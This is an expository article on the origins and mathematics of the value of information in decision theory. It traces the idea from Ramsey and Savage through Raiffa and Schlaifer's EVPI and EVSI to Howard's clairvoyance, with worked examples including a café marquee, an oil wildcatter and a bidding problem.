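# The origins of "value of information" in decision theory: Schlaifer, Raiffa and Howard

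## Deciding under uncertainty, and why evidence is worth having

The value of information is the most a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing. The concept belongs to decision theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on facts the chooser does not yet know. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa developed it for samples and tests at Harvard Business School around 1960, and Ronald Howard of Stanford University extended it in 1966 to any uncertain factor in a decision.

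Suppose a café owner has planned an outdoor concert for tomorrow and must decide tonight whether to hire a marquee for $300. The concert will bring in $1,000 if the weather is dry or there is a marquee, but only $200 if it rains and there isn't one. The owner thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. Without the marquee, the average profit is 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $200 = $760. With it, the profit is $700 for certain, so the owner should go without. If a friend could tell the owner tonight, with certainty, whether it will rain, the owner would hire the marquee only if rain was coming. The profit would then be $1,000 with probability 0.7 and $700 with probability 0.3, an average of $910. That is $150 more than the average without the friend's answer, so the owner should pay at most $150 for it.

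An ordinary forecast is worth less. If the forecaster is right 80% of the time, on wet days and dry days alike, a forecast of rain raises the owner's probability of rain from 30% to about 63%, and hiring becomes the better choice. A forecast of dry weather lowers it to about 10%, and the owner still doesn't hire. Averaged over both forecasts, the profit is $838, so the forecast is worth $78. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's terms, $150 is the expected value of perfect information and $78 is the expected value of sample information.

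The vocabulary for such problems largely follows the statistician Leonard J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition, 1972). An *act* is an option open to the decision maker, and a *state* is a way the world may be that affects what the act yields. The *payoff* is what a given act yields in a given state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer to inspect it first. Using the saucer lets the cook find out whether the egg is rotten without risking the other five, but it leaves a saucer to wash.

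The *prior* is the set of probabilities the decision maker assigns to the states before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the set assigned afterwards. By Bayes' rule, a state's posterior probability is its prior probability times the probability of the evidence in that state, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The *expected value* of an act is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of the state in which it occurs.

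Losing $800 may matter far more to one café than to another, so money is not always the right scale for payoffs. *Utility* is a number assigned to each consequence so that a person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if maximising expected utility under some set of personal probabilities. The value of information is the fee at which choosing with the information becomes no better than choosing without it. If the person values money linearly, this fee equals the expected gain in dollars from having the information.

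### Why free evidence cannot lower expected utility

The forecast in the example raised the average profit, which illustrates a general theorem that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. The table splits each act's expected profit by forecast. The $188 entry, for instance, is 0.24 × $200 for days when rain is forecast and it rains, plus 0.14 × $1,000 for days when rain is forecast but it stays dry.

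| | Forecast: rain | Forecast: dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marquee | $188 | $572 | $760 |
| Marquee | $266 | $434 | $700 |
| Better act in each column | $266 | $572 | $838 |

Someone who chooses now must pick one row and take its total, while someone who chooses after the forecast can pick the larger entry in each column. No row can have a higher total than the bottom line, because every entry in a row is at most the largest in its column.

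The general proof is the same comparison in symbols. Write P(s) for the prior probability of state s, u(a, s) for the utility of act a in that state, and P(e | s) for the probability of result e there. The entry for act a and result e is

g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) u(a, s).

In each state the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1, so summing g(a, e) over the results gives back the ordinary expected utility of a. Choosing now is therefore worth maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e). After result e the person picks the act with the highest posterior expected utility, and by Bayes' rule that act also has the largest g(a, e). Choosing later is worth Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e), and

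Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).

The two sides differ only in the order of summing and maximising, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*. They are equal when the same act is best after every result with nonzero probability. Evidence that cannot change the choice is therefore worth nothing, even if it changes beliefs. A forecaster who is right only 55% of the time would move the owner's probability of rain to 34% or 26%. The marquee is worthwhile only above 37.5%, so the owner should pay nothing for that forecast.

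Savage distinguishes this case from evidence that is "utterly irrelevant", meaning that its results are equally probable in every state. Such evidence changes no prior and is useless in every decision, so people with quite different opinions can agree that it is useless. The 55% forecast, by contrast, is useless only to someone with this owner's prior and payoffs.

The theorem concerns expectations, so the evidence may still mislead in a particular case. On 14% of days, the 80% forecaster predicts rain but the sun shines, and the owner wastes $300. The theorem also requires that the evidence cost nothing and that observing a state not change it. Savage counts trouble and distress as costs along with money. To show how observation can change a state, Skyrms cites a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he is sure it is, because he lit it to check. Factories that test fuses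 by blowing them have the same problem.

The person must also know in advance that they will revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Someone who expected to misread every forecast would have good reason to avoid forecasts. Finally, the acts must not be evidence about the states. Skyrms notes that the theorem can fail in versions of decision theory that count acts as evidence.

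Evidence may shift some probabilities without making any fact certain, as a glimpse in poor light can. Skyrms, building on work by Paul Graves, shows that the result still holds as long as the person's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after the glimpse.

### Ramsey, Savage and Good

Several people discovered the theorem. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes asked whether, of two equal probabilities, one ought to prefer the one based on more knowledge, and found the question "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in January 1930, sketched an answer in two manuscript pages headed "Weight or the Value of Knowledge". Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) reports that Skyrms found the pages in 1986 and that they were published only in 1990.

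Ramsey used a curve that plots the expected utility of the best available act against the probability of some uncertain proposition. For the café owner, the curve slopes down from $1,000 when rain is impossible to $700 when its probability is 37.5%, and is flat from there on. At 30%, it is at $760. The 80% forecast changes the owner's probability of rain to either 63% or 10%, and a straight line between those two points on the curve is at $838 when the probability is 30%. The $78 gap is the value of the forecast. The line can never pass below the curve, because the curve never bends downwards.

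Ramsey assumed a continuous range of acts, with a different best act for each probability. The curve therefore bends everywhere, and any evidence bearing on the proposition has positive value. With only two acts, the curve has straight stretches, and evidence that keeps the owner's probability within one of them, as the 55% forecast does, has no value. Savage later used the same picture to show that no observation can add more than the gap between the curve and the line joining its two ends, which for the café owner is $910 − $760 = $150.

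Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who spent 1929/30 at Cambridge, published a related argument in 1931. She compared two people making the same series of bets, one of whom learns an extra fact before each bet. Torsell illustrates this with a bag of coins whose colours indicate their bias. A bettor who sees the colour can make every choice the other can, and can sometimes do better. Hosiasson's argument covers only repeated bets and relies on assumptions about frequencies that, as Torsell observes, it does not seem to need.

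Savage stated the result in a general setting in 1954 and explained it in one line: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Any act available before looking is still available afterwards. In his example, a shopper at a grocery can buy up to three pounds of grapes, which are poor, fair or excellent with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The utilities are as follows.

| Pounds bought | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Expected |
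|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 | ½ |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | 6 | −1 |

Without any evidence, the shopper does best to buy one pound. Before buying, the shopper may taste a few grapes or ask another customer, with five possible results running from discouraging to very encouraging. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign a purchase to each result, and the best plan is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the results improve. Its expected utility is about 1.26, so the observation is worth 0.26. Knowing the quality exactly would raise the expected utility to 2. A shopper who knew the quality would never buy two pounds, but two pounds is the best compromise after a fairly encouraging result, because the quality is still uncertain.

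Philosophers usually cite a later proof, which I. J. Good published in a three-page note in 1967. Good was replying to A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the evidence to one based on part of it, if both are correct relative to the evidence they use. Good answered that using all the evidence can be expected to lead to a better bet. Torsell records that Good acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer's treatment of sampling, so the philosophers' standard source drew on the earlier Harvard work.

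These proofs compare looking with not looking. The mathematician David Blackwell took up the harder problem of ranking one experiment against another for every possible decision. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) showed that one experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem if adding random noise to its results can reproduce the other. For example, reversing the 80% forecaster's reports at random five times in twelve makes them equivalent to the 55% forecaster's. That paper proved the converse only for two states. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removes that limit. Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked this way. A forecaster who never misses rain but often raises false alarms may suit one business, while another may need one with the opposite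 faults.

### How Raiffa and Schlaifer came to work together

The Harvard work grew out of statistics, where most people in the 1950s distrusted priors. Abraham Wald of Columbia University had recast statistics as a theory of decisions, in which a rule assigns an act to every possible sample. A rule is inadmissible if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald found the rules worth keeping by assuming a prior and computing the best rule for it. With finitely many states and bounded losses, this method finds every admissible rule, a result set out in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*. But Wald did not treat the prior as anyone's opinion about the world. It was "just a mathematical technique", Raiffa said in Fienberg's interview *The Early Statistical Years* (2008).

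A statistician who refuses to assign prior probabilities cannot calculate the value of information. To work out what a sample is worth before taking it, one must average over its possible results, and the probabilities of those results depend on the probabilities of the underlying states, such as high or low demand. Without a prior, the statistician can say how the sample would behave in each state but cannot give it a single expected value.

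This account of Raiffa's change of mind comes mostly from his own recollections, in the 2000 interview and the memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002), more than forty years after the events. Raiffa was a mathematician from the University of Michigan who had worked on game theory and military operations research. After Wald died in an air crash, Columbia hired Raiffa to teach Wald's theory to Wald's students. He also had to teach the usual courses on significance tests, confidence intervals and unbiased estimates, and came to think this material "largely irrelevant" to decisions. For him, a typical problem was deciding how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown. Sampling customers helps with that decision by refining the probabilities of different levels of demand, but knowing whether to reject a hypothesis about demand does not determine how many units to order.

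There was also a logical objection to standard statistical tests. Suppose ten trials yield nine failures and then a success. The experimenter may have planned to run ten trials, or to stop at the first success. The data are identical and bear equally on the unknown success rate, yet a standard test of whether that rate is one half gives a p-value of about 1.1% under the first plan and 0.2% under the second. Raiffa could not see why it should matter what the experimenter would have done if the results had been different. A 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff, using a principle that Chernoff credited to Herman Rubin, persuaded him to assign priors and maximise expected utility. He became what he calls in his memoir a "closet subjectivist", keeping his conversion quiet among colleagues who thought personal judgement had no place in science.

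In 1957 Harvard offered Raiffa a joint post in its new statistics department and its business school. He expected to spend most of his time among the statisticians, but then he met Schlaifer. Schlaifer had a doctorate in ancient history, according to the obituary *B School Professor Schlaifer Dies at 79*. He had joined the Business School in 1947 and took over its statistics course when the only statistician there retired. By Raiffa's account, he read Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, the founders of the classical methods, and decided that they did not address a manager's main problem, deciding what to do under uncertainty. He then built a theory of decisions based on managers' own probabilities, without having read Wald or Savage.

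Raiffa called Schlaifer a genius and was not a neutral witness, but Savage supports the main point of his account. Savage's 1971 preface describes Schlaifer's ideas as "developed wholly independently" of Savage's own book and of other writing in the same vein, and as "more down to earth". Schlaifer set them out in *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* (1959), a 732-page textbook.

Schlaifer had taken only one course in calculus, so Raiffa tutored him. Raiffa remembered explaining some linear algebra in the morning and hearing from Schlaifer by the afternoon how to apply it to a business problem. Statisticians who accepted the case for priors still complained that the calculations were too hard for practical use, and the two men set out to prove them wrong. They started the project in 1958, according to the memoir, and wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1959 and 1960,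 according to the interview. The book came out in 1961.

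## Raiffa and Schlaifer: the value of perfect and sample information

Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* so that people could use priors and utilities in what the foreword calls "the economic analysis of typical sampling problems". For example, a factory manager deciding how many items to inspect could compare the value of each sample size with its cost. The book is a reference work for specialists. It was the first mathematical work that Harvard Business School's Division of Research published, and Raiffa told Fienberg that it sold perhaps 300 copies. A later paperback from MIT Press reached many more readers.

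### The four-move tree

Raiffa and Schlaifer drew a sampling problem as a tree with four moves:

1. The decision maker chooses an experiment, such as a sample of 50 items. Taking no sample is one of the options.
2. Chance determines the result.
3. The decision maker chooses an act.
4. Chance reveals the state.

Every path through the tree ends in a known payoff, and the decision maker finds the best plan by working backwards from these payoffs. For each possible result of an experiment, they average each act's payoffs using the posterior probabilities and keep the act with the highest average. They then average these highest values over the possible results, subtract the cost of the experiment, and pick the experiment with the highest net value.

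The probabilities at moves 2 and 4 depend on a prior, so Raiffa had little use for such trees at Columbia. He recalls drawing them so often at the Business School that people called him "Mr. Decision Tree".

### EVPI, EVSI and the net gain

Suppose the decision maker values money linearly, and write v(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s. The best that someone can expect by choosing now is

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) v(a, s).

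The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning the state before choosing:

EVPI = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ v(a, s) − V₀.

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from seeing a result e before choosing:

EVSI = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) v(a, s) − V₀.

The expected net gain of sampling is the EVSI minus the cost of the sample.

Another way to calculate EVPI uses *opportunity loss*, the difference between an act's payoff and the payoff of the best act for the true state. If the café owner goes without a marquee, the loss is zero in dry weather and $500 in rain, because a marquee would have raised the profit from $200 to $700. With a 30% chance of rain, the expected loss is $150, which equals the EVPI.

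An act's expected loss is what a person with perfect information would expect to earn, minus what the act is expected to earn. The first amount is the same for every act, so the act with the highest expected payoff always has the lowest expected loss. That lowest loss is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), since perfect information would reduce it to zero.

A sample reduces the expected loss too, and the EVSI is the size of the reduction. Since no loss can be negative, the EVSI cannot exceed the EVPI. The 80% forecast cuts the café owner's expected loss from $150 to $72.

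This limit is useful because calculating EVPI requires no knowledge of the experiment. Anyone can reject an experiment that costs more than the EVPI without analysing it further. The limit may be far above the experiment's true value, though. Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, cites an example from the 1961 book in which the EVPI is 70 but the experiment is worth only 25.25. Ponssard's tighter limit is 35.83.

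### The oil wildcatter

Raiffa's best-known example comes from his 1968 textbook. A wildcatter, or independent oil prospector, must decide whether to drill at a site. Drilling costs $70,000 and brings in nothing if the hole is dry, $120,000 if it is wet and $270,000 if it is soaking. For $10,000 the wildcatter can first take seismic soundings, which show whether the rock below has no structure, an open structure or a closed structure, which is the most promising.

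The table gives the net payoffs in thousands of dollars and the probability of each sounding in each state. *The Oil Wildcatter*, a Harvard University class handout adapted from the textbook, has the same figures in a slightly different form. Cobb and Shenoy's *Hybrid Influence Diagrams Using Mixtures of Truncated Exponentials* (2012) gives the same probabilities.

| State | Prior | Payoff from drilling | No structure | Open | Closed |
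|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | −70 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Soaking | 0.2 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Drilling without soundings has an expected value of 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20, which is more than the zero from not drilling. Someone who knew the state would drill only when there was oil and would expect 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 55. The EVPI is therefore 55 − 20 = 35, which is also the expected loss from drilling without soundings, since there is a 50% chance of losing 70. The soundings cost 10, which is less than the EVPI, so they are still worth considering.

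The next step is to work out what the wildcatter would do after each result. The probability of finding no structure is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.41. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a dry hole is then 0.30 / 0.41, or about 73%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Result | Probability | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Expected payoff from drilling | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
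| No structure | 0.41 | 73% | 22% | 5% | −30.5 | Walk away |
| Open | 0.35 | 43% | 34% | 23% | 32.9 | Drill |
| Closed | 0.24 | 21% | 38% | 42% | 87.5 | Drill |

This plan's expected value before paying for the soundings is 0.41 × 0 + 0.35 × 32.9 + 0.24 × 87.5 = 32.5. The EVSI is 32.5 − 20 = 12.5, and the expected net gain is 2.5. Strat (2013) solves the same tree in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* and reaches the same plan, with an expected value of $22,500 after the fee.

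Even after the soundings, the wildcatter has a 20% chance of drilling a dry hole and an 11% chance of passing up a site that has oil. Together these mistakes have an expected cost of 22.5, which is the part of the EVPI that the soundings do not capture.

A small change in the probabilities can also make the soundings not worth buying. If the wildcatter thinks a dry hole slightly less likely, at 45%, and keeps wet and soaking in the same proportion, the soundings are worth about $9,600, which is less than their price, though buying them would lose less than $500 on average. They are worth buying only if the probability of a dry hole is between about 46% and 70%, and they are worth most, about $19,000, at 61%, where drilling and walking away are equally good. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) uses ranges of probabilities instead of single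 figures, and its best plan is to drill without testing.

Attitudes to risk also matter, because subtracting the cost from the EVSI assumes that the wildcatter values money linearly. The wildcatter in the Harvard handout has $100,000 and would only just accept an even chance of losing it all or gaining $300,000. If having nothing has a utility of 0 and having $400,000 has a utility of 1, then having $100,000 has a utility of 0.5. Other answers in the handout put $40,000 at 0.25 and $200,000 at 0.75. If straight lines connect these points, drilling blind has an expected utility of about 0.46 and taking the soundings about 0.49. Both are below 0.5, so the wildcatter should do neither. A smoother curve through the same points can raise the soundings above 0.5, so the decision depends on details of the curve that the answers don't determine.

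### Preposterior analysis and conjugate priors

*Preposterior analysis* means working out, before any data arrive, what one would believe and do after each possible result. Schlaifer coined the term, and his students changed it to "preposterous". The wildcatter has only three results to consider, but a survey or a set of measurements may have thousands, and each needs its own posterior. Critics considered this calculation too hard for practical use.

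Raiffa and Schlaifer's solution was the *conjugate prior*. A family of priors is conjugate to a sampling process if the posterior always belongs to the same family, so that updating changes only a few numbers. For an unknown success rate, the conjugate family is the beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of successes and failures. Someone whose prior has counts of 3 and 7 expects a success rate of 30%. After 8 successes and 12 failures, the counts are 11 and 19, and the expected rate is about 37%.

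The method works when a few numbers can summarise a sample of any size, as the counts of successes and failures do here. Special cases dated back to at least the nineteenth century, but Fienberg told Raiffa that he had found no earlier general treatment. In *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* (2006), Fienberg credits the two men with developing conjugate priors for the exponential families, a large group that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. Conjugate families are convenient, but they may contain no distribution that matches what an expert thinks.

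### Finding the best sample size

Suppose a company can accept a venture or refuse it and gain nothing. Its prior for the gain from accepting is a normal distribution with mean m = 100 and standard deviation σ = 200, in thousands of dollars. Before deciding, the company can buy observations at 2 each. Each observation equals the true gain plus random error with a standard deviation of s = 400.

The normal distribution is conjugate here. The prior carries as much weight as s²/σ² = 4 observations, so after n observations with average ȳ the posterior mean is

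(4 × 100 + nȳ) / (4 + n).

The company should accept the venture if this is positive. Before sampling, the company does not know what the posterior mean will be, but it can work out how it is distributed. It is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation

d = σ √(n / (n + 4)).

A larger sample increases d because it can change the company's opinion more. With unlimited data, d would equal the prior standard deviation of 200.

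Without a sample, the company would accept. A sample helps only when it produces a negative posterior mean, since the company then refuses and avoids the expected loss. Averaging these avoided losses gives the normal-loss formula:

EVSI = d × L(|m| / d), where L(t) = φ(t) − t[1 − Φ(t)].

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t. With d = 200, the EVPI is about 39.6. At 2 per observation, a sample of 20 or more would cost more than that, so it cannot be worth taking.

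| Observations | d | EVSI | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4 | 5.9 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 141.4 | 20.0 | 8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 149.1 | 22.4 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 154.9 | 24.3 | 12 | 12.3 |
| 12 | 173.2 | 30.3 | 24 | 6.3 |

Five observations are best. The company should then refuse the venture if they average below −80, which has about a 25% chance of happening.

An additional observation can add more value than the one before it. The first observation adds 5.9 and the second adds 6.4, because a single observation seldom changes the decision. If observations cost 6 each, buying one would lose money but buying two would not. If setup costs exceeded 12.4, the company should not sample at all.

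Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) trace the formula to Raiffa and Schlaifer and extend it from two options to three in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*. When no formula fits, a computer can simulate the results, as Schell does in *Optimizing sample size the economic way* for a problem in which the size of the measurement error is uncertain. With a setup cost of $150 and $2 per observation, the best sample size Schell tries is 30, which costs $210 and is worth about $298.

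The same method applies to the stocking problems that interested Raiffa. In Linköping University's *More on value and cost of information*, a shop must decide whether to stock 100, 50 or 0 units of a product without knowing what share of customers will buy it. Asking one customer is worth 0.83, asking two is worth 1.09, asking five 1.62 and asking ten 2.05. If each answer costs 0.5, the shop should ask just one customer.

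### Comparison with significance and power

Researchers usually choose a sample size differently. They set a *significance level*, the chance of finding an effect when none exists, and a *power*, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Typical choices are 5% and 80%. For a test of whether the venture's gain differs from zero, with 80% power if the true gain is 100, the required sample is about

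(1.96 + 0.84)² × (400 / 100)² ≈ 126 observations.

These would cost 252, more than six times what perfect information is worth. The tests also lead to different decisions from the same data. With five observations, the average would have to exceed about 350 to differ significantly from zero, but the company should accept the venture at any average above −80.

Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, make a similar case about marketing experiments, in which a firm tries two versions of an advertisement or website on some customers and gives the better one to the rest. If the versions are equally good, wrongly concluding that they differ does not reduce profit, yet this is the mistake the significance level is meant to prevent. The usual sample-size formula also leaves out the total number of customers, and a firm that gets a non-significant result still does not know which version to use.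 Feit and Berman choose the sample size that maximises expected profit, counting the sales lost by showing some customers the worse version during the test.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers, and the standard deviation of their responses is ten times that of the firm's prior for each version's average. Feit and Berman's formula, which maximises profit, gives a sample of about 430 customers per version. The usual formula gives about 1,570 if the firm wants to detect a difference of one prior standard deviation. As responses get noisier, the profit-maximising sample grows at most in proportion to their standard deviation, while the usual sample grows with its square.

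The usual method, which sets a fixed limit on false positives, has an advantage when nobody can estimate the consequences of a mistake. A scientific finding may influence many later decisions by people with different aims, and setting the limit doesn't require them to agree about payoffs. A company deciding on one venture can estimate the payoffs, so it has less reason to use that method.

### Do subjective priors belong in science?

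The value of information depends on a prior probability, which may be a matter of judgment, and Raiffa's colleagues at Columbia wanted no "squishy judgmental probabilities". Two experts may disagree about the chance of a dry hole without either having made a mistake, so the same soundings could be worth buying for one and not for the other.

Raiffa liked to quote Savage's reply, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void", where the void was the refusal to use judgement at all. The wildcatter's problem shows why judgement is hard to avoid. One plan is to take the soundings and drill unless they show no structure. Compared with drilling without them, this plan leaves the wildcatter on average 32 better off if the hole is dry, 25 worse off if it is wet and 30 worse off if it is soaking. These figures need no prior, but choosing between the plans means deciding how much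 weight to give each state. With the wildcatter's prior, the average is 0.5 × 32 − 0.3 × 25 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.5, the net gain found earlier. Raiffa and Schlaifer accordingly described Bayesian decision theory as "a completion of classical theory".

Critics also doubted that real experts would supply probabilities. Raiffa, Schlaifer and their students asked them, including design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated, but their answers depended on the wording of the questions, so the interviewers learned to ask each question in different ways and have the experts resolve any contradictions. Most experts were also overconfident. The ranges that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true value contained it only about a third of the time.

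That error makes information look less valuable than it is. If the company's prior for the venture were too narrow by this amount, the standard deviation should be about 313 instead of 200, and the EVPI would be about 81 instead of 39.6. A subjective prior can be usable and still badly wrong. Checking experts' past estimates against what happened is one way to detect such errors.

Raiffa and Schlaifer's reply is most convincing when one person or firm has to make a decision. Raiffa called the subjective approach right "certainly for business decisions". Scientists write for readers with many different priors, but they can report how probable their data are in each state and let readers apply their own priors. Raiffa complained in the 2000 interview, long after he and Schlaifer had moved on from sampling problems, that the older methods still dominated university teaching. Robert Kass, a statistician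 at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that this had begun to change over the previous ten years.

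## Howard: the value of knowing one uncertain factor

Soon after publishing their 1961 book, Raiffa and Schlaifer lost interest in sampling problems. With their Harvard colleague John Pratt they wrote a 1,000-page classroom version, which McGraw-Hill distributed in 1965 in a blue cardboard binder and which became known as the "blue monster", but they left it unfinished for decades. Raiffa had by then worked through the Business School's teaching cases and found that few of them fitted the four-move tree. A typical decision involved several uncertain factors at once. A production manager might have a view about one and a marketing specialist about another, and often nobody could sample either, so Raiffa came to think of the sampling model as "hobbling".

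One of the studies that took Raiffa beyond it was Jackson Grayson's thesis on oil wildcatters (1960), which he supervised. Grayson wanted to describe how wildcatters made decisions, and Raiffa persuaded him to ask how they should make them. The problem turned out to involve not only whether there was oil, and how much, but also how wildcatters should share their risks and when they should form a syndicate.

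Ronald Howard came to similar problems from engineering. In his doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he developed policy iteration, a method of finding the best long-run policy for a system that changes partly at random. He often talked with Raiffa before moving to Stanford in the mid-1960s. Matheson and three co-authors (2026), in *Engineering Good Decisions*, trace the name "decision analysis" to a seminar that Howard gave for executives at General Electric. When a participant asked whether his methods could help with a decision about nuclear waste, Howard answered "Of course", then spent the night wondering how they could. Shachter and Derby, in a tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, report that he first considered the name "decision engineering" but worried that it suggested manipulation.

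Smith and von Winterfeldt's *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (2004) dates Howard's first use of the term "decision analysis" to a 1966 paper. Raiffa had been teaching a course in decision analysis since 1964, and learned much later that Howard had independently chosen the same name. Stanford University's *Ronald Howard* also gives 1964 as the year Howard defined the profession, so it is hard to say who used the name first. By March 1970 the name was established enough for the journal *Management Science* to rename its decision theory department "decision analysis", with Howard as editor.

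### Clairvoyance

Howard published *Information Value Theory* in 1966 as well. The paper starts from the work of Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication in 1948. Shannon measured information by improbability. Learning that an event with probability p has happened conveys log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss conveys one bit. This measure suits telephone engineers, because the capacity a message takes up doesn't depend on what it means to the recipient.

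Howard pointed out that if losing all one's money on the stock market is as probable as eating whale steak for supper, Shannon's measure treats news of the two events as equal. A measure built only from probabilities cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker, because that also depends on the consequences.

In a problem with several uncertain factors, Raiffa and Schlaifer's EVPI is the value of learning all of them at once. It doesn't tell a manager which factor to investigate. Howard therefore imagined a clairvoyant who will reveal any one factor for a fee. Rice (1974), in *The Economics of Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis written under Howard, writes that the clairvoyant "knows the exact value of any uncertain variable".

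Write x for the factor in question and r for everything else that is uncertain. For someone who values money linearly, clairvoyance about x is worth

Σₓ P(x) maxₐ Σᵣ P(r | x) v(a, x, r) − V₀,

where V₀ is again the best expected payoff from choosing now. The decision maker hears x, picks the best act while still uncertain about r, and averages over the possible answers. Health economists now call this quantity the expected value of partial perfect information.

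### The bidding problem

Howard's example is a firm bidding for a contract. The firm wins if it bids less than its lowest rival, and its profit is then its bid minus the cost of the work. It knows neither the cost nor the rival's bid. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1 million, the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2 million, and the two are independent.

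A bid of b wins with probability 1 − b/2, and the average cost is 1/2, so the expected profit is

(1 − b/2)(b − 1/2).

The expected profit is zero at b = 1/2 and b = 2 and highest halfway between them, at b = 5/4. At that bid, the firm wins three times in eight and makes 3/4 on average when it wins, so its expected profit is 9/32, or 27/96.

If the clairvoyant reveals that the cost is c, the same reasoning gives a best bid of 1 + c/2 and an expected profit of (2 − c)²/8. The expected profit averages 28/96 over all possible costs. Clairvoyance about the cost is therefore worth 1/96, or about $10,400.

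If the clairvoyant reveals the rival's bid instead, the firm bids just under it whenever it is above 1/2, the average cost, and otherwise doesn't compete for the contract. The firm wins three times in four, again with an average profit of 3/4 when it wins, so its expected profit is 9/16, or 54/96. Knowing the rival's bid doubles the firm's expected profit, because it wins twice as often at the same average profit, so this clairvoyance is worth 27/96, or about $281,000.

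A firm that knows both figures bids just under its rival's bid whenever that bid exceeds its own cost. For a given cost c, its expected profit is (2 − c)²/4, which averages 56/96 over the possible costs.

| The firm knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Its cost, c | 1 + c/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The rival's bid | Just under it, if above 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
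| Both | Just under the rival's bid, if above c | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The same example supports Howard's point about Shannon. Suppose the clairvoyant will say only whether a factor lies in the upper or lower half of its range. The answer conveys one bit whichever factor the firm asks about, but it is worth about $7,800 for the cost and $31,250 for the rival's bid. If the firm learns that the rival's bid is in the lower half, it knows that a bid of 5/4 would certainly lose, so it bids 3/4 instead and has some chance of a profit. Learning which half the cost is in only moves the best bid up or down by 1/8.

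Few decisions have such simple formulas, and calculating the value of a piece of evidence usually means considering every set of probabilities that could result from it. Rice found that this is unnecessary for a large class of problems, those in which the payoff is a quadratic function of the decision and the uncertain factors. In these problems, the value of any evidence depends only on how far it is likely to move the factors' expected values. In the bidding problem, evidence about the cost is worth one-eighth of the variance of the firm's revised estimate. Rice also applied the result to decision analysis itself, treating each further interview with an expert or run of the computer as an experiment that might not be worth its cost.

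### Why the values do not add up

The cost and the rival's bid are independent, so the firm learns nothing about one from the other. Yet knowing both is worth 29/96, while the values of knowing each alone add up to only 28/96.

The extra 1/96 arises because knowing the rival's bid makes knowing the cost more useful. A firm that doesn't know the rival's bid never bids below 1, which is the most the work can cost, so it cannot lose money and knowing the cost only helps it adjust its margin. A firm that does know the rival's bid will go as low as 1/2, where the work may well cost more than the price. If it also learns the cost, it can turn down the contracts between 1/2 and 1 that would lose money, which gains 1/96 on average. It can also take profitable contracts below 1/2 it would otherwise have let go, which gains another 1/96. Knowing the cost is worth 2/96 to this firm, twice what it is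 worth to a firm that doesn't know the rival's bid.

The separate values can also add up to more than the joint value. Keisler (2005), in *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, calls information about two uncertainties superadditive if resolving both is worth more than the sum of resolving each alone, and derives the conditions for this in choices like the venture discussed earlier, which a company could accept or refuse. Suppose the venture's gain is the sum of two independent and equally uncertain factors, with an overall standard deviation of 200 as before. The normal-loss formula gives these values, in thousands of dollars:

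| Expected gain | Learning one factor | Sum of the two | Learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 112.8 | 79.8 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 39.9 | 39.6 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 16.7 |

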